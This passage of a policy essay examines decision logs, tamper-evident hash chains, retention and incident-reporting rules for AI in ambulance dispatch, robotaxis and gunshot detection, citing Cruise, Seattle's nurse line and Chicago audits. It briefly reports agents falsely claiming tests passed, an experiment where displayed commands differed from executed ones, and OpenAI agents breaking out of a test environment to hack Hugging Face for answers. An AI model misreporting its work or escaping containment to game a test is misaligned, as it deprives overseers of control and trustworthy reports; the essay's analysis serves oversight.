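The 4.1-second response time in the record is reliable only if the same clock timed both the recommendation and the dispatcher's answer. The provider's server may instead record when it sent the recommendation, while the ambulance service's computer records when the dispatcher answered. If each clock can be off by up to two seconds in either direction, the interval can be off by up to four. The real response time could then be anywhere from 0.1 to 8.1 seconds, so the record can't show whether the dispatcher had time to read the screen.

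More accurate clocks help, but they don't remove the delay between the server sending a recommendation and the screen showing it. It is simpler to have the dispatcher's computer record when the recommendation appears and when the dispatcher responds. The provider and deployer still need to compare their clocks regularly and log the difference, so an investigator can line up their records. The ISO/IEC draft tells providers to explain and justify the accuracy of their timestamps, which at least makes them consider what the timestamps are for.

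### When the log is wrong

A log can also misstate what happened, and software agents make this more likely because they write fluent accounts of their own work. An agent may report that the tests passed when it never ran them. If the log consists of the agent's reports, this false report becomes part of the evidence. The program that runs the tests should log their results, and the file system should log file deletions.

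*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) makes a related distinction between a model's output, an agent's decision and its action. It proposes an auditable chain from source data through recommendation, decision and action to effect, with a minimum set of fields for each stage and an entry whenever one agent hands work to another. The last field for call 617 follows this principle by showing that the nurse line's phone system received the call. An entry made by the dispatch software could show only that the software had tried to transfer it.

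The log should also record the text on the supervisor's screen, alongside the command that ran. Anthropic's planted-command experiment changed only the text on the screen, so a log of the commands that the agent ran would have shown testers approving something harmless, when most of them had approved something that looked dangerous. The opposite error is more worrying in real use, because a user may approve a harmless description and the agent may then run something else.

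Someone may also alter the log afterwards. UNECE requires "adequate protection against manipulation" for the lane-keeping recorder, and Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes similar wording in the draft global rule for driverless cars. Neither passage prescribes a method. A common one for computer logs is the hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing a single character produces a completely different one. The system calculates a fingerprint for each entry from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

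fingerprint *n* = hash(fingerprint *n* − 1, entry *n*)

If a manager changes the response time for call 617 from 4.1 to 14.1 seconds, the fingerprints for that call and every later one no longer match. The manager could recalculate them all in moments, so the service has to send its latest fingerprint to an outsider regularly, perhaps every hour. The outsider learns nothing about the callers but can later prove that the log has changed.

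A hash chain makes tampering with a log detectable, but it doesn't show whether the entries were correct when they were recorded or whether any are missing. To catch missing entries, an auditor could compare the number of phone calls in the log with the telephone company's count.

### Storage and the time to sue

Storage costs are a poor reason to keep a sparse dispatch log. A service that takes 1,000 calls a day and stores two kilobytes of text for each would accumulate about 2.2 gigabytes in three years. A 200-kilobyte screenshot per call would add about 220 gigabytes, and three minutes of telephone-quality audio per call would add roughly 1.6 terabytes. All of this would fit on one ordinary hard disk, though a service would also want backups and proper security.

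Robotaxi video takes far more storage. One camera recording at five megabits per second produces more than two gigabytes an hour, and a car has many cameras. The company doesn't need to keep all of it. The 30 seconds of video around each request for help, from three cameras, takes up less than 60 megabytes.

A more serious problem is that the service may delete the log before anyone asks for it. In England, an adult generally has three years to sue for a personal injury. A service that deletes its logs after the AI Act's minimum of six months could destroy the evidence two and a half years before that deadline. It can keep the records of any call that leads to a complaint or an investigation, but the family in call 617 may not suspect for a year that software was involved. It would be better to keep the small text record until the time to sue has passed, and to delete bulky or intimate material,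 such as audio, sooner unless someone has asked the service to preserve it.

CEN's draft European standard would require that, if a hazard could cause irreversible harm, such as a death after a misdirected call, the provider keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. How long that takes is a matter of judgment, and a provider that wants to keep less will tend to estimate a shorter time.

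Vehicle recorders have a fixed capacity, so they keep each entry for less time when the vehicle is used heavily. Regulation 157 lets new entries overwrite the oldest, and a note in the text equates 2,500 entries with about six months' use. A car that drove ten times as much, with the same number of entries per mile, would overwrite them in under three weeks. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* tells manufacturers to state the retention period for use in the UK. Stating the period doesn't prevent data loss, but it lets buyers and insurers plan for it.

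### The objection that logging is surveillance

The record of call 617 shows how quickly the dispatcher worked, to a tenth of a second, and that they didn't open the audio. With such records for every call, a manager could rank staff by speed or question anyone with more overrides than average. Dispatchers who knew this would change how they worked to look good in the log. They might open the audio on every call without listening, or keep a caller waiting an extra ten seconds before accepting, to look careful. The log would then be less accurate as well as more intrusive.

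Callers have an even stronger complaint. A person phoning about a suicidal son has no practical way to object when the service stores the conversation, a transcript and a risk score for years, even though a leak could do serious harm.

A log with little detail doesn't protect workers. If the only entry is "accepted", the blame falls on the person who accepted. A more detailed record can show that a dispatcher had six calls waiting, an outdated summary and a form that favoured the wrong answer. This is a good reason to collect the data, but it doesn't justify letting line managers browse it.

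The rules offer some safeguards. Article 26 requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but not to get their agreement. The ISO/IEC draft requires organisations to protect information according to the purposes the logs are used for, and discusses limiting what they collect and removing identities. Regulation 157 provides an example of removing identities. Where national law requires it, data retrieved with the crash record omit the date, the time and anything that identifies the car or its user. The timing of each entry is given only as the number of seconds before the crash, which is enough to reconstruct the sequence.

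Codes such as D-14 give dispatchers limited protection, because in a control room with five people on shift, anyone with the rota can work out who D-14 is. Restricting how the records are used would protect dispatchers more. The service could give managers only team-level figures, allow access to an individual's records only for a defined investigation, and keep a separate log of everyone who opens them. Many countries already protect pilots in a similar way by restricting the use of cockpit voice recordings outside accident investigations. Dispatchers should also be able to see their own records.

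Deleting callers' data protects them better than storing it securely. The text record for call 617 needs the symptoms, the times and the software's output, but not the wife's name or address. The service could store her name and address separately, under a key that only an investigator may use, and delete the audio once it is satisfied that the call went well.

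## When must a bad decision be reported?

Suppose the woman in call 617 dies. The ambulance service has a log showing that the software worked from an old transcript and that a busy dispatcher accepted its recommendation. Other services may be running the same software with the same delay, and they would want to know. But the log won't reach them unless a rule requires someone to report the death.

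A reporting rule has to specify a trigger, the causal link required between the system and the harm, who must report, a deadline, a recipient, the follow-up and a penalty for failing to report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) finds that existing proposals make different and even conflicting choices about these elements. A flaw in one element can make the others ineffective. For example, if only the software firm must report, but only the ambulance service knows that the patient died, a one-hour deadline will not get the death reported.

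Reporting rules differ in which events they cover. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems. A US federal order requires reports of crashes involving automated vehicles, and California lets police officers report driverless cars that break traffic laws. US aviation has voluntary reporting, and many of the reports describe near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not.

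| Part | AI Act, Article 73 | US crash order | California notice | Aviation reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death or another listed harm | Crash | Traffic violation | Anything that seemed unsafe |
| Causal link | Reasonably likely, direct or indirect | None, if the system was on within 30 seconds of impact | None | None |
| Who reports | Provider | Company | Police officer, then company | Pilots, controllers and other staff |
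| Deadline | 15, 10 or 2 days | 5 days, or monthly for minor crashes | 72 hours | None, but 10 days to earn protection |
| Recipient | National authority | NHTSA | DMV | NASA |
| Follow-up | Provider investigates; authority acts within 7 days | Possible investigation or recall | Possible limits on the fleet | Safety alerts and a public database |
| Penalty for silence | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Daily fines | Action against the permit | None |

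### When the harm passes through a person

Under the AI Act, an incident or malfunction counts as serious if it leads "directly or indirectly" to one of four harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to their health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "indirectly" covers harm that comes through a supervisor's decision. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), a system's failure causes a harm if the harm would not have happened in the same form without the failure. In one example, a system wrongly classifies a patient as low-risk, so a doctor misses a condition they would otherwise have found easily. Call 617 follows the same pattern, with a dispatcher in place of the doctor. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *European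 Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), takes such examples as a sign that the Commission wants a broad reporting duty. The duty should be broad, because a provider could otherwise avoid reporting by having a person click "accept" on every decision.

Causation is harder to establish when the patient was already ill. Suppose ten callers are having heart attacks, the software sends all ten to the nurse line, and all ten die. An ambulance would have saved three of them, but nobody can tell which three. Each death had a 30 per cent chance of being avoidable, so none meets a "more likely than not" test. The draft mentions both that test and a looser one, under which a reasonably likely link is enough. Article 73 itself requires only a "reasonable likelihood". Under the looser test, the provider would arguably have to report all ten deaths. The final guidance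 should adopt that test explicitly, because reporting is meant to give early warning and the stricter test would let ten identical failures go unreported.

The draft also excludes incidents due to wrong or unexpected use and "unexpected errors" by users, an exception that providers could stretch. The software firm in call 617 could argue that the dispatcher's failure to open the live audio was an unexpected error. This argument is weak, because an error that most people make is not unexpected. The AI Act itself treats automation bias as a foreseeable risk, and most testers in Anthropic's planted-command experiment failed to refuse a dangerous command. But the provider makes the first decision about whether to report, so the Commission would do well to state that the exception does not cover such errors.

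EU law on medical devices deals with user error better than the AI Act does. Its definition of an incident, which the European Commission quotes for comparison, includes errors users make because of a product's ergonomic features. The AI Act's definition doesn't mention ergonomics. Under the medical definition, a regulator could treat the form in call 617 as part of the fault, because it made "nurse line" a much easier choice.

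It is also unclear whether an ordinary mistake counts as a malfunction. The Commission describes a malfunction as a failure to work as intended or to perform as well as the provider claims in its technical documentation. If the provider claims 98 per cent accuracy, software that gets 20 of 1,000 decisions wrong meets that standard. But the Commission lists misclassifications among its examples of incidents and malfunctions, which suggests that one wrong output is enough. Otherwise, providers could reduce the number of errors they have to report by claiming lower accuracy.

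A pattern of errors may be reportable even if no single error is. Under the draft, a breach of fundamental rights counts only if it interferes with those rights significantly and on a large scale, as when recruitment software excludes people by ethnicity. Dispatch software that regularly underrated callers who speak through an interpreter might qualify. A temporary outage probably wouldn't count as a disruption of infrastructure, because the disruption must be irreversible. The Commission's examples of irreversible disruption include contaminated water and essential records that nobody can restore. If the dispatch software failed for six hours and then recovered, the provider would have to report it only if someone was seriously harmed.

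### The clock starts when someone notices

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider must report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which harms people's collective interests in several member states. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

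The ambulance service will usually learn of a death before the software firm does. The AI Act requires a deployer who identifies a serious incident to inform the provider immediately. Under the Commission's draft, "immediately" means within 24 hours, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

All these deadlines depend on someone being aware of the incident, but in call 617 people know at first only that a patient died. The service would discover the software's part only by comparing the log with the recording, so a service that never reviews accepted recommendations can meet every deadline by staying unaware. The rule would work better if the deadlines ran from when a reasonably careful organisation would have noticed the incident, because both the provider and the deployer would then have a reason to look for incidents.

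After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authority before altering the system in any way that could affect later analysis of the causes. The European Commission counts software updates, configuration changes and modified log files as possible alterations. This rule would help preserve version 8.3 for the engineer's test, since a routine update might otherwise replace it. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, which can include a recall or withdrawal from the market, according to Latham & Watkins.

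### A duty with nothing to apply to yet

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because it is outside the postponed sections, as the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows. But probably nobody has to report anything under it before 2 December 2027. It covers only high-risk systems, and the European Union postponed the article that determines which systems are high-risk, along with most of the other high-risk rules. A regulator could argue that Annex III already describes the systems clearly enough. The regulator would then be demanding incident reports from providers who don't yet have to build in logs. Existing systems get extra time, so a public ambulance service with unchanged software might not fall under the duty until August 2030.

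The European Commission does not appear to have issued its final guidance by early December 2026 either, although the AI Act set a deadline of 2 August 2025. It published a draft on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). It listed the guidance as still in preparation in a document accompanying its proposal to delay the high-risk rules.

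Even when the duty starts, Article 73 will require providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws to report only breaches of fundamental rights. This spares them from reporting the same death twice, but the only regulator to hear of the death may be one with no particular reason to ask about the software.

The AI Act's separate reporting duty for the most powerful general-purpose models already applies, but it is disputed whether it covered an incident in July 2026. During an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, conclude that the reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois arguably didn't apply. Three of the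 four categories in those laws require actual harm, starting at bodily injury. The fourth requires that a model deceive its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. In the EU, Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the incident reportable, and OpenAI did disclose it to the EU's AI Office. But TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the duty begins once a model is on the market, and OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was never released. Arnold and Llerena object that companies often can't know whether such conditions are met until someone has investigated, and a report is supposed to prompt that investigation. The same objection applies to dispatch if a provider must prove causation before it reports.

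### Crashes and traffic violations

Under the US crash-reporting order, the duty to report a crash doesn't depend on what caused it. NHTSA, the vehicle safety regulator, issued the order in June 2021 to companies that make or run automated vehicles and cars with advanced driver assistance. A company must report a qualifying crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, regardless of who was at fault or whether a person had taken over by then. Without the 30-second window, a crash could go unreported because the system handed control back just before impact.

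The version that took effect on 16 June 2025 gives companies five days, instead of one, to report the most serious crashes, such as those that kill someone, send someone to hospital or involve a pedestrian. For driverless cars, they also report less serious crashes once a month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000.

Under this order, Waymo had to report the collision with the child in Santa Monica, but not the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin, which led to no crash. The order is much better for collecting data on collisions than on supervision. An assistant's wrong answer gets into the data only if a crash follows and the company mentions the answer in its account of the crash. NHTSA could remove the second condition by adding a question to the form that asks whether the vehicle sent a person any question in the minute before the crash, and what the person answered.

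California's notices of noncompliance cover some events without a crash, such as a driverless car running a red light. Police officers used to have nobody to ticket in these cases. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the formal notice an officer now gives the manufacturer when its car commits a moving violation. Since July 2026, the manufacturer has had 72 hours to respond to the DMV. The notice is not a fine, but the DMV can limit the size of a manufacturer's fleet and where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive.

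The notice is the only one of the four reports that someone outside the company initiates, so a company can't suppress it by deciding that nothing went wrong. But an officer has to witness the violation or learn of it in time, and most traffic violations happen with no police around. An officer also can't see whether the car or an assistant misread the light. The notices will therefore show some of what driverless cars do wrong, but not how often. They will also contain little about the people who supervise the cars unless the DMV requires companies to include this in their responses.

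### What Cruise left out

A company can file a required report on time and still hide the worst part of the incident. On the night of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and drove away. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over with the woman trapped underneath. The car dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour, before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

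Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next morning. Their press statement mentioned the other driver and the taxi's braking but not the dragging, and the video they showed reporters ended before it. That day they met officials from NHTSA, the DMV and the city. Cruise said it played the full video in these meetings, though a poor internet connection interrupted it in some of them, and nobody from the company mentioned the dragging aloud. The DMV said it saw only the footage up to the first stop. Cruise left the dragging out of its first written report to NHTSA, due within one day under the order at the time, and out of the fuller report due after ten days.

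The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded after a collision, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned. In December it dismissed nine executives and cut about 900 jobs, roughly a quarter of its staff.

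In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to California's Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement that postponed the prosecution on condition of good behaviour. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, having spent more than $10 billion on it. The fines totalled about $2.1 million, so losing the permits did far more damage. The power to suspend a licence is probably a regulator's best deterrent for a company that depends on one.

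The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found no evidence that the company's leaders or staff had meant to deceive regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. According to its report, staff had planned to show the video without explaining it. That explanation is more worrying for the design of reporting rules than a deliberate lie would be, because penalties may deter liars but do less about people who focus on the other driver's guilt and persuade themselves that the rest is unimportant.

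NHTSA set the right trigger, a short deadline for the first report and ten days for the second. The weak point was the narrative, which the company wrote itself. The omission would have been much harder if NHTSA had asked about everything the vehicle did until it finally came to rest and had required a copy of the recording with the report. A dispatch service could make a similar omission, for instance by reporting that "a trained dispatcher reviewed the recommendation" without adding that the review took 4.1 seconds. The incident report should therefore include the log entry as well as the service's summary.

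### Learning from near misses

The ambulance service could have found out about its slow transcript without a death. In the example of 1,000 calls, the dispatcher corrected eight of the software's errors, any of which could have revealed the same fault. Aviation has collected evidence from corrected errors like these for fifty years.

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what an approach clearance allowed them to do. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by setting up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the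 agency that could take away their licences, so NASA has run the system since 1976.

A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends NASA an account of what happened, with their name on a separate strip. Analysts read it and may phone the reporter with questions. They then remove everything that identifies the reporter and return the strip, stamped with the date, as proof of the report. If the report reveals a hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it. NASA also adds many of the anonymous reports to a searchable public database.

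Reporters get two kinds of protection. The FAA may not use the report itself to punish them, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. And if the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation but won't impose a fine or suspend a licence, provided that the reporter:

- broke the rule inadvertently
- reported within ten days
- has no recorded violation in the past five years

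The second protection also excludes accidents, crimes and a lack of competence. The system therefore protects individuals who admit honest mistakes that did not lead to an accident, but not an airline after a crash.

One reason not to copy the system wholesale is the number of reports it would produce. NASA receives about 100,000 a year. If dispatchers at an ambulance service that takes 1,000 calls a day corrected eight software errors a day and reported each one, they would file 2,920 reports a year. A hundred such services would file 292,000, nearly three times NASA's total, and most would describe the same few faults. Counting corrections in the log would be an easier way to track routine errors. Written reports could then focus on what a count can't show, such as a fault nobody had seen before or a dispatcher's explanation of why they nearly accepted bad advice.

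People outside aviation also have less incentive to report. A pilot who makes a mistake may lose a licence, so a promise not to suspend it is valuable. Pilots also share the danger with their passengers. Dispatchers and remote assistants mostly fear their employer, and a regulator's promise of leniency does not stop a manager from dismissing them. They would need a legal ban on retaliation like the one in the EU's Platform Work Directive, which protects people who override a platform's software. Companies have even less reason to volunteer reports, since a firm that reports its near misses looks worse than a competitor that doesn't. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission states in its template for general-purpose models that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which helps a little but is far less than a pilot gets.

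The strongest objection is to granting immunity in exchange for reports. If a robotaxi company could avoid penalties by filing a confidential report, Cruise might have filed one on 3 October and kept its permits. The people it hurt could also have found it harder to learn what happened. This is a reason to give immunity to staff but not firms, and to exclude cases of serious harm, much as aviation does.

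Companies could instead report near misses in bulk. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for many less urgent events, which could be aggregated and anonymised so that firms aren't punished for looking for problems. For dispatch or robotaxis, this could be a quarterly count of corrected errors by type, with a short account of anything new. A voluntary system can't provide that count, because nobody knows what share of near misses people report. A rise in reports might mean more danger or just more trust in the system.

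The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has terms for both harm and near misses. According to the European Commission, the OECD calls an event an "AI incident" if it results in actual harm and an "AI hazard" if it is potentially harmful. The OECD's common reporting framework, published in February 2025, is a standard form with 29 items, seven of them mandatory. It lets authorities in different countries compare cases, but reporting is voluntary, with no deadline or penalty.

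The OECD's definition of an incident is also wider than the AI Act's, because it covers "one or more AI systems" and a series of events as well as a single one. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* criticises the Commission's draft guidance for assuming that one system fails once and causes one harm. For example, dispatch software might send an ambulance two minutes late, traffic software might then route it down a busy road, and a hospital system might turn it away at the door. The patient could die even if no single delay would have been fatal. The Commission says it wants to align with the OECD wherever possible, so it could adopt this part of the definition.

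### The thousand calls under each rule

In the example of 1,000 calls, 20 callers got the wrong response, 12 because the dispatcher accepted a software error and eight because the dispatcher overrode a correct recommendation. Suppose that two of the 12 accepted errors and one of the eight wrong overrides led to a death or serious harm, and that the other 17 callers recovered anyway or got an ambulance they didn't need.

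The two American vehicle rules don't apply to dispatch, so the table uses a hypothetical dispatch version of the crash order, under which a service would report any death or serious harm after a call that the software assessed. A dispatch version of California's notice would depend on an outsider, such as a hospital doctor, noticing that the ambulance should have come sooner.

| Rule | 12 software errors accepted | 8 errors introduced by the dispatcher | 8 software errors corrected |
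|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | 2, if someone finds the link | 0 | 0 |
| Dispatch version of the crash order | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Dispatch version of the California notice | Those an outsider notices | Those an outsider notices | 0 |
| OECD definitions | Up to 12, as incidents or hazards | Probably 0 | 8, as hazards |
| Aviation-style reports | Those staff notice and report | Those staff notice and report | Up to 8 |

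The AI Act would not require a report of the death that the dispatcher caused, because the software's advice was right. This is defensible in a law about AI products, but the ambulance service needs to know about all three cases. Someone who reads only the Article 73 reports would also overrate the dispatcher, whose errors never appear in them.

A dispatch version of the crash order would capture all three, but they would be hard to find because the regulator would receive more reports about good decisions than about bad ones. Most vehicles aren't about to crash when the software takes over, whereas many people who call an ambulance are already in danger. At the Copenhagen rate, about seven of the 1,000 callers would be reporting a cardiac arrest, and most of those patients die even if everyone does the right thing.

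A narrower trigger would work better. The service could report every patient who died or needed emergency admission within, say, 24 hours of a call for which it sent no ambulance. It wouldn't have to prove that the software caused the harm, and it could find the cases by matching its call records with hospital and death records, without waiting for someone to suspect a mistake. If the three seriously harmed callers had all gone to the nurse line, the rule would catch all three, including the woman in call 617. It would also catch some patients whose condition worsened after a reasonable decision, so a clinician would have to read each file before anyone blamed the software or the dispatcher.

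## Can anyone tell whether the system sent help to the right place?

An ambulance service has to know which callers didn't get an ambulance straight away, and what became of them, to match its calls with hospital and death records. Seattle's dispatchers use software much like the invented system behind call 617, but the city stopped tracking how long some of these callers wait. American police forces that use gunshot detectors have better records, because officers report what they find at the scene. City auditors have checked the alerts against those reports, but they and the company that sends the alerts disagree about what the reports prove.

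### Seattle's nurse line

The Seattle Fire Department has worked since 2019 with Corti, the Danish company whose cardiac arrest software the Copenhagen trial tested. At first the department used Corti's AI only to check completed calls, but in December 2023 it began using it on live ones. The software listens to every 911 medical call and, if the caller's problem seems minor, prompts the dispatcher to transfer the caller to a nurse line in Texas. Beekman's *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (2026), a Seattle Times investigation, reports that the department had not told callers about the software. The public had no chance to review it, and the city had not assessed it under its surveillance ordinance.

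American Medical Response (AMR), the city's ambulance contractor, runs the nurse line. Its nurses can give advice, arrange a remote consultation, send an Uber to take the caller to a clinic, or order an ambulance. According to Beekman's *Seattle 911 nurse line faces scrutiny over ambulance delays, lack of oversight*, most transferred callers still go to hospital by ambulance, so a wrong transfer usually causes a delay. Nobody at the city knows how long the delays are. AMR's ambulances used to have an hour to arrive, but when the nurse line opened in February 2022, the Fire Department exempted nurse-ordered ambulances from that limit and stopped tracking them.

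The department does count transfers. In a press release, Corti (2024) quoted the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, as crediting Corti's technology with "over 50 percent more referrals" to nurses. In May 2026 a department spokesperson corrected the increase to 32 per cent. Neither figure shows whether the prompts did any good. Suppose dispatchers used to transfer 1,000 callers a year and now transfer 1,320. The increase would be 32 per cent whether the extra 320 callers all had sprained ankles or ten of them were having heart attacks. Some of the increase might also have happened without the software, for example as dispatchers got used to the nurse line.

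The prompts were supposed to make dispatchers more consistent, because some used the nurse line more than others. Sayre told a symposium in 2025 that this hadn't happened. His result is some of the best evidence for the city's claim that its dispatchers are in charge, because their transfer rates should have moved closer together if they all did what the screen suggested. The evidence is weak, however, because dispatchers can also transfer callers whom the software hasn't flagged, so their rates could differ even if they all followed every prompt. The department could settle the question by publishing, without names, how often each dispatcher follows a prompt.

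Assistant chief Chris Lombard told Beekman that dispatchers have "the ultimate authority" and that the department doesn't penalise them for ignoring prompts. If so, Seattle has met one of the harder conditions for giving people a real role in decisions. But dispatchers also need to hear what happened to the callers they transferred, so they can find out when they were wrong and learn which prompts to distrust.

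Sayre told the same symposium that the next step was to use the system for more serious calls. A year later, the department still had no figures to share on whether the AI helped callers. Beekman reports in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* that officials told a council committee later in 2026 that the University of Washington was evaluating the system. Sayre is a professor at that university, so the city should say who is running the evaluation. It should also say whether the evaluators can see AMR's waiting times. The fire chief, Harold Scoggins, told the committee that AMR is responsible for tracking these calls because "they are now out of our system".

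### The death of Pamela Hogan

The best-known delay on the nurse line came before the prompts. Beekman's *AMR settles wrongful death lawsuit over Seattle woman's 10-hour ambulance wait* reports that on 8 April 2022 Pamela Hogan, aged 71, called 911 with severe knee pain. A dispatcher transferred her to the nurse line, where she said that she was trapped in bed and couldn't eat, drink or reach the bathroom. The nurse ordered an ambulance and recommended care within four hours. Hogan called 911 four more times that evening. The ambulance arrived more than ten hours after her first call. By then she was no longer answering her phone, and the crew left after three minutes, apparently without seeing her. Six weeks later someone found her body on the floor beside her bed.

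Hogan's estate sued the city and AMR in 2025. The defendants said there wasn't enough evidence that the delay had killed her. Someone had made calls from her phone about two days later, which suggests that she was still alive. There was no autopsy, and the medical examiner gave the cause of death as probable heart disease. The estate's experts thought that lying immobile for so long had probably made her heart problems worse. The judge declined to dismiss the case and found that the city had owed her a duty of care. In summer 2026 the estate dropped its claim against the city and, a few hours later, settled with AMR on confidential terms, so no court decided whether the delay had caused her death.

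Corti's AI prompts can't have led the dispatcher to transfer Hogan to the nurse line, because the department introduced them 20 months after she called. But the department had already rebuilt its call-taking around other Corti software, and an investigator could fairly ask whether that contributed to the transfer.

The OECD's incident monitor nevertheless links the AI to the lawsuit. Its entry, *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls*, describes the software as "contributing to delayed emergency responses and at least one wrongful death lawsuit". An AI system wrote the entry, which carries a warning that it doesn't represent the OECD's official views. The error probably arose because the Seattle Times covered the nurse line, Hogan's death and the AI in one series of articles, and the system inferred cause and effect from their appearing together. The newspaper's articles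 are also inconsistent about when the AI began screening calls. Its article on the settlement says 2024, while its original investigation says December 2023.

The entry might be partly right by accident. If the prompts sent more people to the nurse line, some of them probably waited longer for an ambulance, and the wait may have harmed someone. But nobody has identified anyone who was harmed this way. Under the OECD's own definitions, the evidence so far supports listing the software as a hazard rather than an incident.

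A database could prevent this kind of mistake by recording when the harm happened and when the system came into use, and flagging any entry where the harm came first. If Hogan had called in April 2024, that check would not be enough, and an investigator would need the decision log to see whether a prompt had appeared during her call. Until someone has checked the log, the entry should describe the link as alleged. Otherwise, if people compare the dangers of different systems by counting entries, their results will partly reflect the newspaper's choice of topics.

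### What Chicago's codes could show

ShotSpotter is the most studied gunshot detection system. When its sensors pick up a bang, software works out the location from the time and angle at which the sound reached each sensor. An employee of the company, now called SoundThinking, listens to the recording and is supposed to decide within a minute whether it was gunfire. These reviewers dismiss most of the sounds and alert the police to those they think were gunfire. In Chicago, police rules called for an immediate dispatch after an alert, so the company's reviewer had the most influence over where the patrol car went.

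Chicago could audit the alerts because its emergency communications office gave each police incident an event number. The responding officers reported the outcome, and the office recorded it under that number as a disposition code. The codes covered particular crimes, incidents that weren't crimes but needed a report, and everything else.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) covers all 50,176 alerts that police responded to between January 2020 and May 2021. Only 4,556 of them, or 9.1 per cent, had a code for a crime that probably involved a gun. Another 8,346 had no code. Even if police had found evidence of a gun crime in all of those, the share would have been 25.7 per cent.

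The most common code, 19-P, stands for "other police service", and officers used it for 29,480 alerts. An auditor can't tell from this code whether the officers searched the street for half an hour or drove past without stopping. The codes also record only what the first response found, so they leave out a casing found the next morning or a wounded person who goes to hospital alone.

The Inspector General also used event numbers to match 1,056 alerts with reports of people whom officers had stopped. Officers recovered at least one gun in 152 of those cases. Another 1,366 stop reports mentioned ShotSpotter but had event numbers that matched no alert. In a sample of 72 of these reports, officers had named the correct alert in 13 but filed them under a different number. In ten others, they cited how often alerts occurred in the area as a reason for the stop or for how they carried it out. A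 false alert can therefore contribute to a search weeks later without the alert's outcome code recording that effect.

SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* objects that a lack of physical evidence doesn't make an alert false. Gunmen leave, pick up their casings or use guns that don't eject any, and witnesses may not want to talk. The company is right about this, and the Inspector General did not claim that the other alerts were false. SoundThinking also argues that the alert is itself evidence of gunfire. This argument is much weaker, because measuring how often alerts are right requires evidence other than the alerts themselves.

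The company also cites a false positive rate of 0.5 per cent. Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* puts the rate for 2022 even lower, at 0.36 per cent of 270,367 alerts. But Edgeworth counted an alert as false only if the police later told the company that no gunfire had occurred. Officers who find an empty street usually can't tell whether a gun was fired, so they have no error to report. Edgeworth found that the accuracy rate didn't seem to depend on how readily police forces reported possible errors, but this is limited reassurance because even the forces that reported readily had no way to recognise most false alerts.

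### What New York added

New York's records separate two results that Chicago's 19-P code can combine. Officers there classify an alert as confirmed, unconfirmed or unfounded, and "unfounded" means that they found another explanation, such as firecrackers. According to New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, published in 2024, police responded to 940 alerts in June 2023:

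| Classification | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% |
| Unfounded | 47 | 5% |

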